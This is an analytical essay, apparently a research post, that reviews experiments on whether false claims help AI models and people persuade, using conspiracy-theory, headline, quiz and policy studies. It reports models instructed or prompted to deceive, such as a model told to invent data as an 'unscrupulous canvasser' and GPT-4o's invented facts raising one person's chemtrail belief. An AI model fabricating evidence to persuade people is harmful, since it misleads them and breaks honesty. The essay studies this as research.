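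Gemini's false claims probably did some of the persuading in its bunking conversations. The models typically made 10 to 20 claims in support of their side, and 88.6% of Gemini's were false. A conversation with 15 such claims would contain fewer than two that scored 40 or above, yet belief rose by 16.1 points. In the earlier debunking experiment, a model that used no evidence or reasoning moved people by only 3.8 points.

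Even for Gemini, the percentage exaggerates how much evidence the model invented. The count includes statements of the conspiracy theory itself as well as claims offered to support it, so a model that keeps repeating that the Moon landing was faked adds to the count without inventing any new evidence. Gemini's results suggest that deleting the false claims would have weakened its case, but not whether true claims would have worked as well. Testing that would require the same model to argue for the same kinds of theory using only accurate claims, and Costello and colleagues ran that test only with GPT-4o.

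## The views that falsehood or truth has an advantage of its own

If true and false claims persuade equally, lying helps only a persuader who is short of true things to say. Some people expect lying to help more than that, because a liar can invent whatever claims would persuade best. Others expect true claims to persuade more, because they have better evidence behind them and readers can partly tell.

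Both views could be correct, because they rest on different comparisons. The argument for falsehood is about honest and dishonest persuaders arguing for the same conclusion, while the argument for truth is about a persuader who is right and one who is wrong, whether or not either lies. For example, someone who debunks a conspiracy theory honestly might be more persuasive than someone who promotes it with lies, but might have been even more persuasive by lying.

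### More messages to choose from

In the cycle lane campaign, an honest campaigner can send only messages whose claims are all true. A dishonest campaigner can send any of those messages, as well as ones with invented claims. If both pick the most persuasive message available to them, the dishonest campaigner's message will be at least as persuasive as the honest one's.

To put this formally, let H be the set of honest messages for some conclusion, F the set of all messages for it, honest or not, and p(m) the persuasive effect of message m. Every message in H is also in F, so:

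maximum of p(m) over F ≥ maximum of p(m) over H

In the earlier example, permission to lie gave a campaigner a 1.5-point advantage if the only true thing to say about the shops was that their sales hardly changed. The advantage disappeared if the honest campaigner knew that most of the shopkeepers wanted to keep the lane.

The inequality allows the two sides to be equal, so it would hold even if no lie had ever persuaded anyone. Lying helps only if some false message is more persuasive than every true one. This is plausible, because a persuader can fit an invented claim to the listener. If a real survey of shopkeepers covers thirty shops in another county, the persuader can invent one that covers the listener's own street and reports whatever figure sounds impressive. Costello and colleagues mention this freedom as a reason why models might be better at spreading false beliefs than at correcting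 them. But the freedom to lie doesn't in itself favor false beliefs, because someone arguing for a true belief can lie too.

The argument also assumes that the persuader chooses well. Nobody knows p(m) in advance, and a persuader with more options has more ways to choose badly. A campaigner who announces that sales along the lane went up tenfold, for example, has chosen a poor message from the larger set.

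The other assumption is that there is no penalty for getting caught. The inequality still holds if readers who spot a lie discount only that message, because p(m) is already lower for that message and a persuader who picks well will avoid it. It fails when getting caught also weakens the persuader's other messages, because the liar then has more messages to choose from but each is worth less. For example, residents who know that a campaigner lies may stop believing the true claims too, so the same honest message might be worth 9 points from an honest campaigner and 5 from a known liar.

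### Explanations for the wrong answer

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that appears to best support the view that falsehood has an advantage. In it, 589 Americans each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), which gave 11,780 observations. After each rating, an AI system labeled the headline true or false, and the participant could revise the rating. The label was wrong about half the time. About half the participants saw only the label, and the rest also saw a short explanation.

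GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, wrote the explanations by completing the sentences "This is TRUE because..." and "This is FALSE because...". The researchers kept the most relevant ones and checked them by hand. One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive healthcare, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation supported this claim by describing a nationwide bus tour for a campaign called "Abortion Without Apology".

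Deceptive explanations moved ratings 0.40 points further than honest ones did on true headlines and 0.29 points further on false ones. The table shows the average ratings after the AI's feedback, calculated from the researchers' regressions.

| Feedback from the AI | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Honest verdict only | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Honest verdict and explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
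| Deceptive verdict only | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Deceptive verdict and explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

Most of the deceptive messages' effect came from the verdict ("this is true" or "this is false"), not the explanation. Changing a bare verdict from honest to deceptive moved the average rating by 0.71 points on false headlines and 1.01 on true ones. Adding an explanation to the deceptive verdict moved it by another 0.25 points in each case.

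The comparison with honest explanations also favours deception, because participants were already fairly good at the task. Judging from these averages and the average changes, their initial ratings were about 2.0 for false headlines and 3.3 for true ones. An honest explanation could therefore lower the rating of a false headline by only 1 point, while a deceptive one could raise it by 3. As a share of the possible change, honest explanations had a larger effect on false headlines (about 40% against 23%) and deceptive ones had a larger effect on true headlines (about 40% against 30%). Danry and colleagues had not planned the comparison, and they did not adjust the size of each change for how far the rating could move.

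The logic of an explanation also affected belief. The researchers called an explanation logically invalid if it could be true without making the verdict true. On false headlines, switching from an honest to a deceptive message raised belief by 0.92 points when the explanation was valid and by about 0.57 when it was invalid. Belief after an invalid deceptive explanation was almost the same as after a deceptive verdict with no explanation, so the invalid explanation seems to have added nothing. On true headlines, invalid explanations did as much harm as valid ones. Readers apparently sometimes noticed that a reason didn't support its conclusion, but that is different from noticing that the reason was false. People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe a deceptive explanation of it.

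The honest and deceptive explanations in this experiment differed in verdict, argument and wording as well as in truth. The labels may not be entirely reliable either. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), a preprint of the same work, also reports results for trivia questions, and the labels in one of its examples are reversed. It labels "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is painted bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are in fact orange.

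### Permission to invent statistics

Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025), in *Tailored Truths*, came closer to testing the larger set because they explicitly allowed a model to make things up. Only 33 people took part. Each had four short debates with GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, and read two written arguments, on topics such as space tourism and importing prescription drugs. Participants rated their agreement on a seven-point scale before and after.

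In the "simple" debates, the model only had to change the participant's mind. In the "stats" debates, the researchers told it to use realistic statistics with sources, and said it could make them up if no real ones existed. In the "personalized" debates, it had the participant's age, gender, job, education, country and personality scores. The "mixed" debates combined the last two approaches. One copy of the model studied the participant, another proposed statistics, and a third used their suggestions to write the reply.

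| Debate | Average shift towards the model's side (with 95% margin) | Chance of a shift towards the model's side |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.78 (± 0.46) | 42.7% |
| Stats | 0.82 (± 0.45) | 43.5% |
| Personalized | 0.48 (± 0.47) | 34.0% |
| Mixed | 1.15 (± 0.45) | 51.0% |

Permission to fabricate added only 0.04 points, but with so few people the margin of error on that difference is roughly 0.6 points either way, or about 10 points on a 0–100 scale. The experiment could easily have missed a large advantage or disadvantage for lying.

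The debates do show how a persuader that is free to lie can fail to benefit from it. One participant supported rules requiring companies to disclose more about their effect on the climate. The model offered statistics on how much the reporting would cost those companies, but this cost is unlikely to bother someone who already wants the rules. Timm and colleagues suggest that the mixed debates worked better because the model chose statistics about things the participant cared about. This is a reasonable guess, but all the differences in the table could be due to chance.

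Even a much larger version of this experiment would not isolate the effect of falsehood. The stats prompt called for statistics and allowed invented ones, and no version allowed only real statistics. The mixed debates also added personal information and private planning. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of fabricated statistics from that of genuine ones.

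### Why the truth might be easier to argue for

True conclusions usually have more evidence behind them, and it fits together. The evidence for the Moon landings includes rocks, tracking records and equipment that later spacecraft have photographed. Someone who doubts one of these can ask about another and get a good answer. The hoax theory relies on a few oddities, such as the rippling flag, and each has an ordinary explanation. Someone defending a true conclusion can therefore keep arguing for longer and answer questions better.

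A liar can try to make up for having less real evidence by inventing some. If readers can't tell invented evidence from real evidence, having more real evidence doesn't make the truth more persuasive. The argument that truth has an advantage therefore needs a second premise, that people are moved more by strong arguments than by weak ones and can recognise at least some falsehoods. Costello and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people are less gullible than many assume.

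Truth could have an advantage even if no one checks a fact during the conversation. An invented claim has to agree with everything the reader already knows and everything else the persuader has said, so each new invention adds another chance of contradiction. A true claim carries less of this risk, although a surprising truth can sound false.

### Telling writers to lie

*Truth over falsehood* (Fay, Ransom and colleagues, 2025), first released as a preprint titled *Truth Wins*, directly supports the view that truth has an advantage. It reports four experiments with 4,607 people. Two experiments used short messages meant to persuade others of a claim, and two used short messages meant to attract attention. People wrote the messages in one experiment of each kind, and GPT-3.5 wrote them in the other.

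The researchers told some writers to use information they believed was true, told others to use information they believed was false, and gave the rest no such instruction. A separate group of people then rated the messages. The truthful messages were more persuasive in every experiment, whether a person or a model had written them. Setionago (2026) reports in *New research suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation* that the false messages often made readers believe the claim less than they had before.

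This is good evidence that readers notice some falsehoods. If they responded to anything that looked like a fact, as the equal-persuasion view suggests, the false messages should have become more persuasive, though perhaps more slowly. Readers' ratings of a message's truth also predicted persuasion better than anything else the researchers measured. That link is harder to interpret, because finding a message convincing tends to make people call it true.

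However, writers in the experiments' false group had to rely on falsehoods, so they lost the true claims that an ordinary liar would mix in and did not have a larger set of messages to choose from. Someone who has to argue for a cycle lane using only false statements is worse off than someone who may add one false statement to two true ones. The instruction may also have led people to write obviously silly things.

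The writers without an instruction are more relevant to the larger-set argument, since they could use true claims, false claims or both. When they aimed to persuade, they mostly told the truth, and readers rated their messages as nearly as truthful as those of the writers who had to be honest. When they aimed to attract attention, they were somewhat less truthful, but this did not make readers more interested or more willing to share. These writers either didn't need lies or didn't know which lies would work. A model trained to persuade might choose its claims better than they did.

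The researchers varied whether writers meant to be truthful or to lie, but writers can make honest mistakes or accidentally say something true while trying to lie. The writers' intention probably also affected how much effort they put in and which arguments they chose, so the advantage of the truthful messages may not come entirely from the accuracy of their claims.

### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

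In a quiz, researchers can vary whether the conclusion is true without telling the persuader which kinds of claims to use. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports a quiz in which 888 people each answered ten two-option questions. Some worked alone, and others chatted with a persuader, either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. They paid quiz takers for correct answers and human persuaders for getting quiz takers to choose the assigned answer.

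Quiz takers chose Claude's answer 88.6% of the time when it argued for the right one and 45.7% when it argued for the wrong one. In a follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, the figures were 91.9% and 34.7%. These gaps don't isolate the persuader's effect, because people who know the answer to a question will pick it whatever anyone says. To measure that effect, we have to compare these quiz takers with those who worked alone, using the researchers' separate measure of accuracy.

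| Persuader | Accuracy working alone | Persuader argues for the right answer | Persuader argues for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% (+12.2) | 55.1% (−15.1) |
| Humans | 70.2% | 78.0% (+7.8) | 62.4% (−7.8) |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% (+8.3) | 57.8% (−17.5) |

Measured this way, the truth's advantage disappears. Human persuaders lowered accuracy as much as they raised it, and both models lowered it more than they raised it. But as with the headlines, most people started out right, so there was more room to move them towards the wrong answer. Odds allow for this better than percentages do. Claude roughly doubled the odds of a right answer when it argued for the truth and roughly halved them when it argued against it. DeepSeek raised the odds by a factor of about 1.7 and lowered them by a factor of about 2.2. These figures are rough because they come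 from averages over many people and questions, but they give no sign that the truth was easier to argue for.

The quiz also provides evidence that people follow a model less after they notice it arguing for a wrong answer. Over the ten questions, the share of quiz takers who accepted Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while the share who accepted its right answers did not clearly fall. Liu and colleagues found a larger drop after obvious failures, in which a quiz taker stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while the model argued for the wrong one. After such an experience, people followed Claude on 60.5% of questions, against 72.6% otherwise, and DeepSeek on 57.4%, against 67.0%.

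Some of this gap may exist because knowledgeable people catch more errors and are harder to persuade anyway. But that should apply equally to human persuaders, and with them the gap was under one percentage point. So people do seem to have held the models' mistakes against them, as the students with feedback did in the earlier puzzle experiments. The larger-set argument fails when this happens, because the model's later messages become less persuasive, including the true ones. This matters most for an assistant that someone uses every day, and little for a model that has a single conversation with a stranger.

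### Large changes of mind

The experiments on conspiracy theories found no consistent difference between the average effects of bunking and debunking, but the size of the changes varied differently among people in the two groups. In the first experiment, 16% of people in the debunking group moved at least 40 points towards the model's side, compared with 7% in the bunking group. Bunking produced more small changes. Costello and colleagues suggest that bunking convinced many people that their theory might have some merit, while debunking convinced fewer people but led them to abandon the theory more fully. They found the same pattern with newer models.

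We would expect this if the truth sometimes comes with decisive evidence. A single fact can rule out a theory about how a building collapsed, but a suspicious detail rarely proves one. The theories in these experiments were also nearly all false. When the researchers fact-checked them, 91% scored below 40 out of 100 for accuracy and 2% scored 60 or more.

Part of the difference comes from the scale. Participants started at an average of 55, so more had room to fall by 40 points than to rise by 40. The published effect sizes imply that the starting ratings had a standard deviation of about 11. If those ratings were roughly bell-shaped, about 90% of people could have fallen 40 points and about two-thirds could have risen 40. Among people with enough room, the figures would be roughly 18% for debunking and 10% for bunking, which is a smaller gap than among all participants.

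Lies can also produce very large changes in belief. One participant's confidence that the government sprays "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o presented a series of invented facts. We can't tell from the comparison whether such cases would have been more or less common if the bunking model had been honest.

### What people are willing to post

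The most one-sided result in favour of truth concerns what people say in public. In their experiment with four newer models, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to rate how likely they would be to share it. For ethical reasons, nobody posted anything. A panel of five language models judged whether each post supported or opposed the theory. The researchers counted a post as shared if its author rated the likelihood above 50 out of 100.

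After debunking, the share of people who would post in support of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. After bunking, the share who would post in support rose by 8.8 points with Claude Opus 4.6, 8.5 with Grok 4 and 4.1 with Gemini 3 Pro, but all three increases could be due to chance. With GPT-5.2, which seldom promoted the theory, that share fell by 20.8 points. In conversations where the model argued for its assigned side, debunking shifted posts about three times as much as bunking.

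A difference in persuasion can't explain this gap, because private beliefs moved by similar amounts in the two groups. The gap was just as large among people whose beliefs had not moved towards the model's side. Costello and colleagues think people are more careful about what they share than about what they believe, since spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. For example, someone might come to suspect that the Moon landing was faked but still not want to tell their friends.

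So the truth may spread better than falsehood even if it persuades no better. That matters a great deal for social media, but it is weak evidence on whether false claims change minds. This advantage also depends on the theory being disreputable. False claims in favour of a popular tax cut would carry no such stigma, and people might repeat them happily.

### What else changed along with the truth

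The experiments for and against each view changed different things, and none changed only the truth of individual claims.

| Study | What the researchers varied | What could change along with it |
|---|---|---|
| Danry and colleagues | Whether the AI's verdict was right | The explanation, its claims and its wording |
| Timm and colleagues | A request for statistics, with permission to invent them | The kind of evidence, and in mixed debates the planning and personal details |
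| Fay and colleagues | Whether the writer meant to tell the truth | The choice and plausibility of the arguments |
| Liu and colleagues | Whether the persuader argued for the right answer | The persuader's intention and the accuracy of its claims |
| Costello and colleagues | Whether the model argued for or against a conspiracy theory | The accuracy of its claims, and whether it challenged the participant's suspicions |

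Only two of these studies test the larger-set argument, because it concerns permission to lie. One had too few debates with invented statistics to detect anything but a very large effect, and in the other, the writers who were free to lie seldom did. The quiz and the conspiracy experiments concern true and false conclusions. They could have detected a large advantage for the truth, but they found one only in the large shifts and the posts.

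A fairer comparison would have both persuaders argue for the same conclusion and let the honest one select only the facts that help its case. *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts* (Allen, Tohidi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment that compared falsehoods with selectively framed facts and found no persuasive advantage for the falsehoods. If that holds more widely, the larger-set argument is correct but matters little, because the best honest message is often about as persuasive as the best dishonest one.

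## Whether statistics on claim counts can separate cause from by-product

To compare falsehoods with selective facts fairly, researchers can write both in advance and randomly assign people to read one or the other. In the 2025 experiments, the models instead produced their claims during the conversations. But Hackenburg and colleagues scored every claim, and some combinations of model and prompt produced many more false ones than others. The team used this variation to test whether false claims were associated with more persuasion than the total number of claims would predict.

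### The regression

A condition in these experiments is one combination of model, persuasion training, prompt and personalisation. For each condition, the researchers took the average change in attitude, the average number of claims, and the average number of inaccurate claims (those scoring 50 or below out of 100). They then fitted this equation:

change = a + bT × total + bF × false

Here a is a constant, bT is the coefficient on the total number of claims, and bF is the coefficient on the number of false ones. The team fitted the equation separately to each of four rounds of conversations, two of which came from the first experiment.

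| Round | bT (with 95% interval) | bF (with 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, first conversation | 1.21 (1.00 to 1.43) | −3.45 (−4.05 to −2.86) |
| Experiment 1, second conversation | 0.43 (0.00 to 0.87) | −0.20 (−4.07 to 3.66) |
| Experiment 2 | 0.49 (0.27 to 0.72) | −0.35 (−0.89 to 0.18) |
| Experiment 3 | 0.31 (0.21 to 0.41) | −0.30 (−0.51 to −0.08) |

Hackenburg and colleagues correctly report that bF was not significantly positive in any round, but all four estimates are negative, and two are clearly below zero.

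### What the coefficients mean

It is tempting to read bF as the effect of adding a false claim to a message. But the total already includes the false claims, so adding one raises both counts and changes persuasion by bT + bF. Replacing a true claim with a false one leaves the total alone and raises only the false count, so its effect is bF. This is easier to see if we split the total into true and false claims:

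change = a + bT × true + (bT + bF) × false

Suppose that each true claim adds 0.3 points. The meaning of bF is then as follows.

| bF | Effect of adding a false claim | Effect of replacing a false claim with a true one |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| 0 | +0.3 | None |
| −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| −0.3 | None | +0.3 |
| −0.4 | −0.1 | +0.4 |

If bF is zero, false claims are as persuasive as true ones. They have no effect only if bF equals −bT. Hackenburg and colleagues offer the lack of a positive bF as some evidence that false claims are a by-product of persuasion rather than a cause. It is evidence that replacing a true claim with a false one doesn't make a message more persuasive, but not that deleting the false claims would leave the message just as persuasive.

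Taken at face value, the estimates from the third experiment support that stronger conclusion. There, bT + bF is 0.31 − 0.30, or 0.01, so adding a false claim had almost no effect on persuasion. The sum is 0.14 in the second experiment and 0.23 in the second conversation of the first, so adding a false claim there increased persuasion, though less than adding a true one.

### Deleting seven false claims

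If each claim adds 0.30 points, whether true or false, deleting the 6.75 false claims in the average highly persuasive conversation would remove about 2 of the 15.9 points, and replacing them with true claims would not reduce the total. This calculation assumes that the twentieth claim adds as much as the second, and that a rate estimated by comparing prompts also holds for these unusually persuasive conversations. It also assumes that no true claim depends on a deleted one, but a true claim could, for example, build on a figure the model invented to answer an objection. The estimate for replacement further assumes that the model has seven more relevant true claims to make.

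The answer changes if we use the coefficients from the regression instead.

| Source of the coefficients | Effect of deleting the false claims (points) | Effect of replacing them with true ones (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal persuasion, at 0.30 per claim | −2.0 | 0 |
| Experiment 1, second conversation | −1.6 | +1.4 |
| Experiment 2 | −0.9 | +2.4 |
| Experiment 3 | −0.1 | +2.0 |
| Experiment 1, first conversation | +15.1 | +23.3 |

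With the third experiment's coefficients, deleting the false claims leaves persuasion about unchanged and replacing them with true ones raises it by two points, a much more encouraging result for honest persuaders. But the estimate of bT + bF, 0.01, is uncertain. Its interval depends on how the errors in the two coefficients are related, which can't be determined from the published intervals. Even at its narrowest, the interval would extend about 0.12 either side of the estimate, so deleting the false claims could lower or raise persuasion by nearly a point.

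The last row can't be right, because it implies that a model could double its persuasiveness just by deleting seven sentences. Something other than the false claims must be producing that coefficient, and it could be distorting the others too.

### Why random prompts don't make claims random

If false claims are a mediator, the information prompt persuades partly by adding them. A *mediation analysis* estimates how much of the prompt's effect comes from false claims by multiplying the number the prompt adds by the effect of adding one. With the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the information prompt raised the number of false claims from about 2.0 to 10.5 per conversation and persuasion by 3.5 points. The 8.5 additional false claims would account for about 2.5 of those points if each added 0.30 points, but for less than 0.1 if each added 0.01.

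The 8.5 figure is reliable because the researchers assigned the prompts at random. They did not randomize the number of false claims, which also depended on the issue and on what the participant wrote, so the estimated effect of adding one false claim is not reliable. For example, if sceptics ask for sources and the model invents them, conversations with more false claims will show less persuasion even if the invented sources make the model more persuasive, because sceptics are harder to persuade.

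A mediation analysis of individual conversations therefore has to assume that, among people assigned the same prompt, no unmeasured factor affects both the number of false claims and the change in attitude. Randomly assigning prompts does not guarantee this.

Using averages by condition, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, avoids the problem with sceptics. But it requires a different assumption, called an *exclusion restriction*, that conditions change attitudes only by changing the numbers of true and false claims. A prompt that also made a model friendlier would break this assumption if friendliness persuades people. The conditions must also change the two counts separately. If false claims were always a fifth of the total, researchers could not separate the effects of true and false claims, however much data they had.

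### Weak models make more mistakes

The exclusion restriction clearly fails in the first conversation of the first experiment. The team used 13 models, from one small enough to run on a phone to GPT-4o. Only 40% of the smallest model's claims were accurate, compared with 85% of GPT-4o's. Among the open-source models the team had trained in the same way, each tenfold increase in the computing power used to build a model was associated with about 1.8 more points of persuasion and a share of accurate claims 5 percentage points higher. Small models also write less clearly and follow an argument less well. A high false count in this conversation therefore largely reflects a weak model, which makes bF much too negative.

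Among the most advanced models, the bias in bF can be upward or downward. Grok-3 was less accurate and less persuasive than GPT-4.5, which lowers bF. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o raises it, because that version was less accurate than the August 2024 version but more persuasive.

Comparing each model only with itself solves this problem, and the published averages for the third experiment allow a rough comparison. Multiplying a model's average number of claims by its average share of accurate claims gives its approximate number of true claims, and the rest are false. The difference between these counts with and without the information prompt is roughly how many true and false claims the prompt added.

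| Model | Additional true claims | Additional false claims | Additional persuasion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 6.5 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Grok-3 | 6.3 | 15.9 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 9.3 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 9.9 | 8.5 | 3.5 |

The prompt added about the same number of true claims to Grok-3 as to the August 2024 GPT-4o, but 14.5 more false ones. Grok-3's persuasion rose by only about one point more than GPT-4o's, with an interval from −1.4 to 3.3. That is 0.07 points per extra false claim, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.23. Of the other two models, the March 2025 GPT-4o gained more false claims than GPT-4.5 but less persuasion, though this difference could also be due to chance.

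These comparisons suggest that an additional false claim adds little, probably less than 0.30 points. They still assume that the prompt changed nothing else, or changed other things equally in every model. A regression on all the conditions, with a separate constant for each model, would use the data better.

### What else a prompt changes

Prompts also affect what kind of claims a model makes. In the third experiment, three of the prompts produced almost the same number of claims but had quite different effects.

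| Prompt | Claims per conversation | Average final attitude (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Lead with facts and evidence | 21.8 | 74.5 |
| Argue like a professional debater | 12.8 | 72.8 |
| Choose freely among all the strategies | 12.4 | 73.6 |
| Show that other people agree | 12.0 | 70.8 |
| Just be as persuasive as possible | 4.3 | 71.7 |

The prompt to show that other people agree produced nearly three times as many claims as the bare instruction to be persuasive, yet it left attitudes 0.9 points lower (interval 0.0 to 1.8). If each claim added 0.31 points, it should have raised them by more than two points. Perhaps people in the experiments didn't much care what others thought about the policy.

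bF could understate how persuasive false claims are. The prompt asked for concrete statistics about local support where possible, and a model that had none may have invented them. If these invented statistics persuaded few people, bF would fall, even though true statistics about local support might have been just as ineffective. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing true and false claims of the same type, such as true survey results with false ones.

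A confident tone would probably bias bF upwards. A model can invent statistics of any precision, and one that makes things up may also express fewer doubts and qualifications. If people respond to the confident tone, the regression will attribute that effect to the false claims. In the 2026 contest, Hackenburg and colleagues counted hedges (such as "perhaps") and two kinds of emphatic words. The AI persuaders used fewer of all three than the human ones did, and adjusting for them did not reduce the AI's advantage, so a confident style is less likely to explain why AI persuades better than people. Messages with more false claims could still sound more confident than other AI messages, which researchers could check by adding the same word counts to the regression on claims.

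Longer messages could also bias bF upwards, if conditions with more false claims had more explanation around each claim. The 2026 finding that the number of claims predicts persuasion better than the number of words suggests that this bias is small. The number of messages could matter too. In the third experiment, the OpenAI models sent about 6.5 messages per conversation under the information prompt and 7.7 under the prompt to listen before arguing. The conversations with the most claims, true and false, therefore had somewhat fewer messages. If additional messages help persuasion, this would bias the coefficients downwards. Fixing the number and length of messages would remove both problems.

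### When total and false claims rise together

Conditions with more claims usually have more false ones, so the two effects are hard to separate. This makes the estimate of bF imprecise but does not in itself push it up or down. The second conversation of the first experiment is an extreme case. It used only GPT-4o, with eight prompts and with or without personalisation, so the regression was based on just 16 averages. The prompts' averages ranged from 0.9 to 8.0 claims. If about 15% were false throughout, as in this model's other conversations in the experiment, the average number of false claims ranged only from about 0.1 to 1.2. Based on the resulting interval for bF, a false claim could be anywhere from four points worse than a true one to nearly four points better, so this conversation provides almost no evidence about false claims.

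Because the two counts rise together, the regression is also biased if each additional claim adds less persuasion than the one before, as the 2026 experiments suggest. In the equation, persuasion rises in a straight line with the total number of claims. If it levels off instead, the conditions with the most claims will persuade less than the line predicts. Those conditions also have the most false claims, so the shortfall will appear in the regression as an effect of falsehood.

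The four models from the third experiment, each with and without the information prompt, give eight pairs of total and false counts. We can use these to estimate how large this bias could be. If each doubling of the total adds 2.6 points, as in the length-and-speed experiment, and a claim's truth makes no difference, fitting the straight-line equation to the eight calculated results gives a bF of about −0.39. The real estimate was −0.30. Levelling off could therefore produce the whole negative coefficient, even if true and false claims persuade equally.

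This calculation uses eight averages and a rate borrowed from another study, whereas the regression used many more conditions. A smaller gain per doubling would also produce a proportionally smaller bias. Even so, the calculation means that the negative coefficient in the third experiment is weak evidence that false claims persuade less than true ones. Refitting the regression with the logarithm of the total would help. An experiment in which some models make many claims with few errors and others make few claims with many errors would be better.

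### Errors in scoring

If the fact-checking model sometimes marks true claims as false and false ones as true, these random errors should pull the estimate of bF only slightly towards zero. Random errors in a measurement usually have this effect because they blur the difference between high and low values, but averaging reduces it. A condition in the third experiment typically contained more than 150 conversations (about 60 with Grok-3), so random errors in single conversations mostly cancel out.

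Errors that happen at a constant rate don't cancel, and they have the opposite effect. Let u be the share of true claims that the checker marks as false, and v the share of false claims that it misses. The measured number of false claims in a condition is then:

measured false = (1 − v) × false + u × true

Substituting this into the original equation gives a coefficient of bF ÷ (1 − u − v) on the measured count. With u at 10% and v at 20%, a real bF of −0.21 would appear as −0.30. Constant errors therefore exaggerate any existing difference between true and false claims, in either direction, but don't create one.

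The error rates may also vary between conditions. For example, the checker may wrongly reject more claims under the information prompt, because obscure research findings are hard to confirm online. This usually pulls bF towards zero, since some of the additional "false" claims are really true. But if obscure claims are also unusually persuasive, that would raise bF, making the direction less certain. Professional fact-checkers tested the automatic scores on messages from only one model, so we can't tell which kind of error matters more. If they scored a random sample from every condition, researchers could see how u and v vary and correct the estimates.

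### Averages over people and issues

An average effect near zero can result from large effects that cancel out. Suppose an invented crime figure raises support by two points among people who know little about policing, and lowers it by two points among an equal number who know enough to recognise the figure as false. Average support in the condition would not change, although the figure affected everyone. This doesn't bias bF as an estimate of the average effect, but it makes bF a poor guide to the effect on any particular person.

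Participants in these experiments differed a great deal. In the most persuasive conversations, attitudes moved by 15.9 points on average, but by 26.1 among participants who had disagreed with the position at the start. Researchers could fit the regression separately for people with different initial attitudes or levels of knowledge, though each average would then be based on fewer conversations.

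Some positions have few true claims to support them, and these may also be harder to persuade people of. If we compared individual conversations, those with many false claims would tend to be about these harder positions, so bF would be too negative. Comparing condition averages mostly avoids this bias because the researchers also assigned issues at random, so every condition has roughly the same mix of easy and hard positions.

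But random assignment can't create true claims for a position that has none, so the average effect over 697 positions could be close to zero even if lying helped considerably on the few dozen with the least evidence. To find out, researchers would need to list the relevant true claims for each position in advance, then test whether bF is higher for positions with short lists.

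## What happens when fabrications are added

In two experiments, researchers deliberately increased the amount of falsehood and randomly assigned who saw it, whereas a regression can only use the false claims that models happened to make. In one, a small part of the 2025 study, the team told a model to invent evidence. In the other, Allen and colleagues compared articles containing fabrications with slanted but accurate ones.

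### An instruction to make things up

In the second experiment of the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues assigned 2,801 participants to talk with Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-source model from Meta. They gave the model the usual information prompt for 961 participants and a deception prompt for the other 1,840. The deception prompt described the model as an "unscrupulous canvasser" and told it to make up data and research findings whenever this seemed more persuasive than the truth.

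The share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 percentage points (interval 0.72 to 4.29), from about 25% to about 28%. Persuasion fell by 0.73 points (p = .157). If the prompt made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six. Hackenburg and colleagues take the result as some evidence that false claims are a by-product, because inaccurate claims increased without a gain in persuasion.

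How far this supports the team's reading depends on how large an effect they could have missed. A p-value of .157 puts the estimate 1.41 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is 0.73 ÷ 1.41, or about 0.52 (the team reports 0.51). A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from −1.74 to 0.28. Taken at face value, the instruction to lie could have made the model less persuasive by nearly two points or more persuasive by about a quarter of a point.

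### A quarter of a false claim

Under the information prompt, the models in this experiment made an average of 9.1 fact-checkable claims per conversation. If we round that up to ten, a rise of 2.51 percentage points in the share of false claims adds about one false claim in every four conversations. Each conversation already had two or three false claims without the instruction to lie.

This change is too small to distinguish between the main views. The table shows what each view predicts if a true claim adds 0.30 points and the deception prompt turned an average of 0.25 true claims into false ones.

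| View | Effect of turning one true claim into a false one (points) | Predicted effect of the deception prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|
| False claims add nothing | −0.30 | −0.08 |
| True and false claims persuade equally | 0 | 0 |
| False claims persuade twice as well | +0.30 | +0.08 |

All three predictions fall well inside the interval from −1.74 to 0.28. If we divide that interval by 0.25, we find that turning one true claim into a false one could make a conversation anywhere from 7 points less persuasive to 1.1 points more persuasive, and the range would be wider if we allowed for uncertainty in the 0.25. The regression on the same experiment gave a range from −0.89 to 0.18. That regression may well be biased, but the randomised comparison is too imprecise to correct it.

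The drop of 0.73 points is also too large for the additional false claims to have caused. Each would have to reduce persuasion by 2.9 points, nearly ten times as much as an average claim adds. If the drop wasn't chance, something else about the comparison probably caused it.

### What else differed

The published deception prompt lacks most of the advice in the information prompt. It doesn't tell the model to look for findings that are new to the participant, cite specific studies or correct common misconceptions. Hackenburg and colleagues call the condition "information with deception", so they may have given the model both sets of instructions. If they gave it only the deception prompt, it may have made fewer claims. At 0.30 points per claim, two or three fewer claims would account for the whole drop. They compared the accuracy of the claims under the two prompts, but don't report comparing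 the number of claims.

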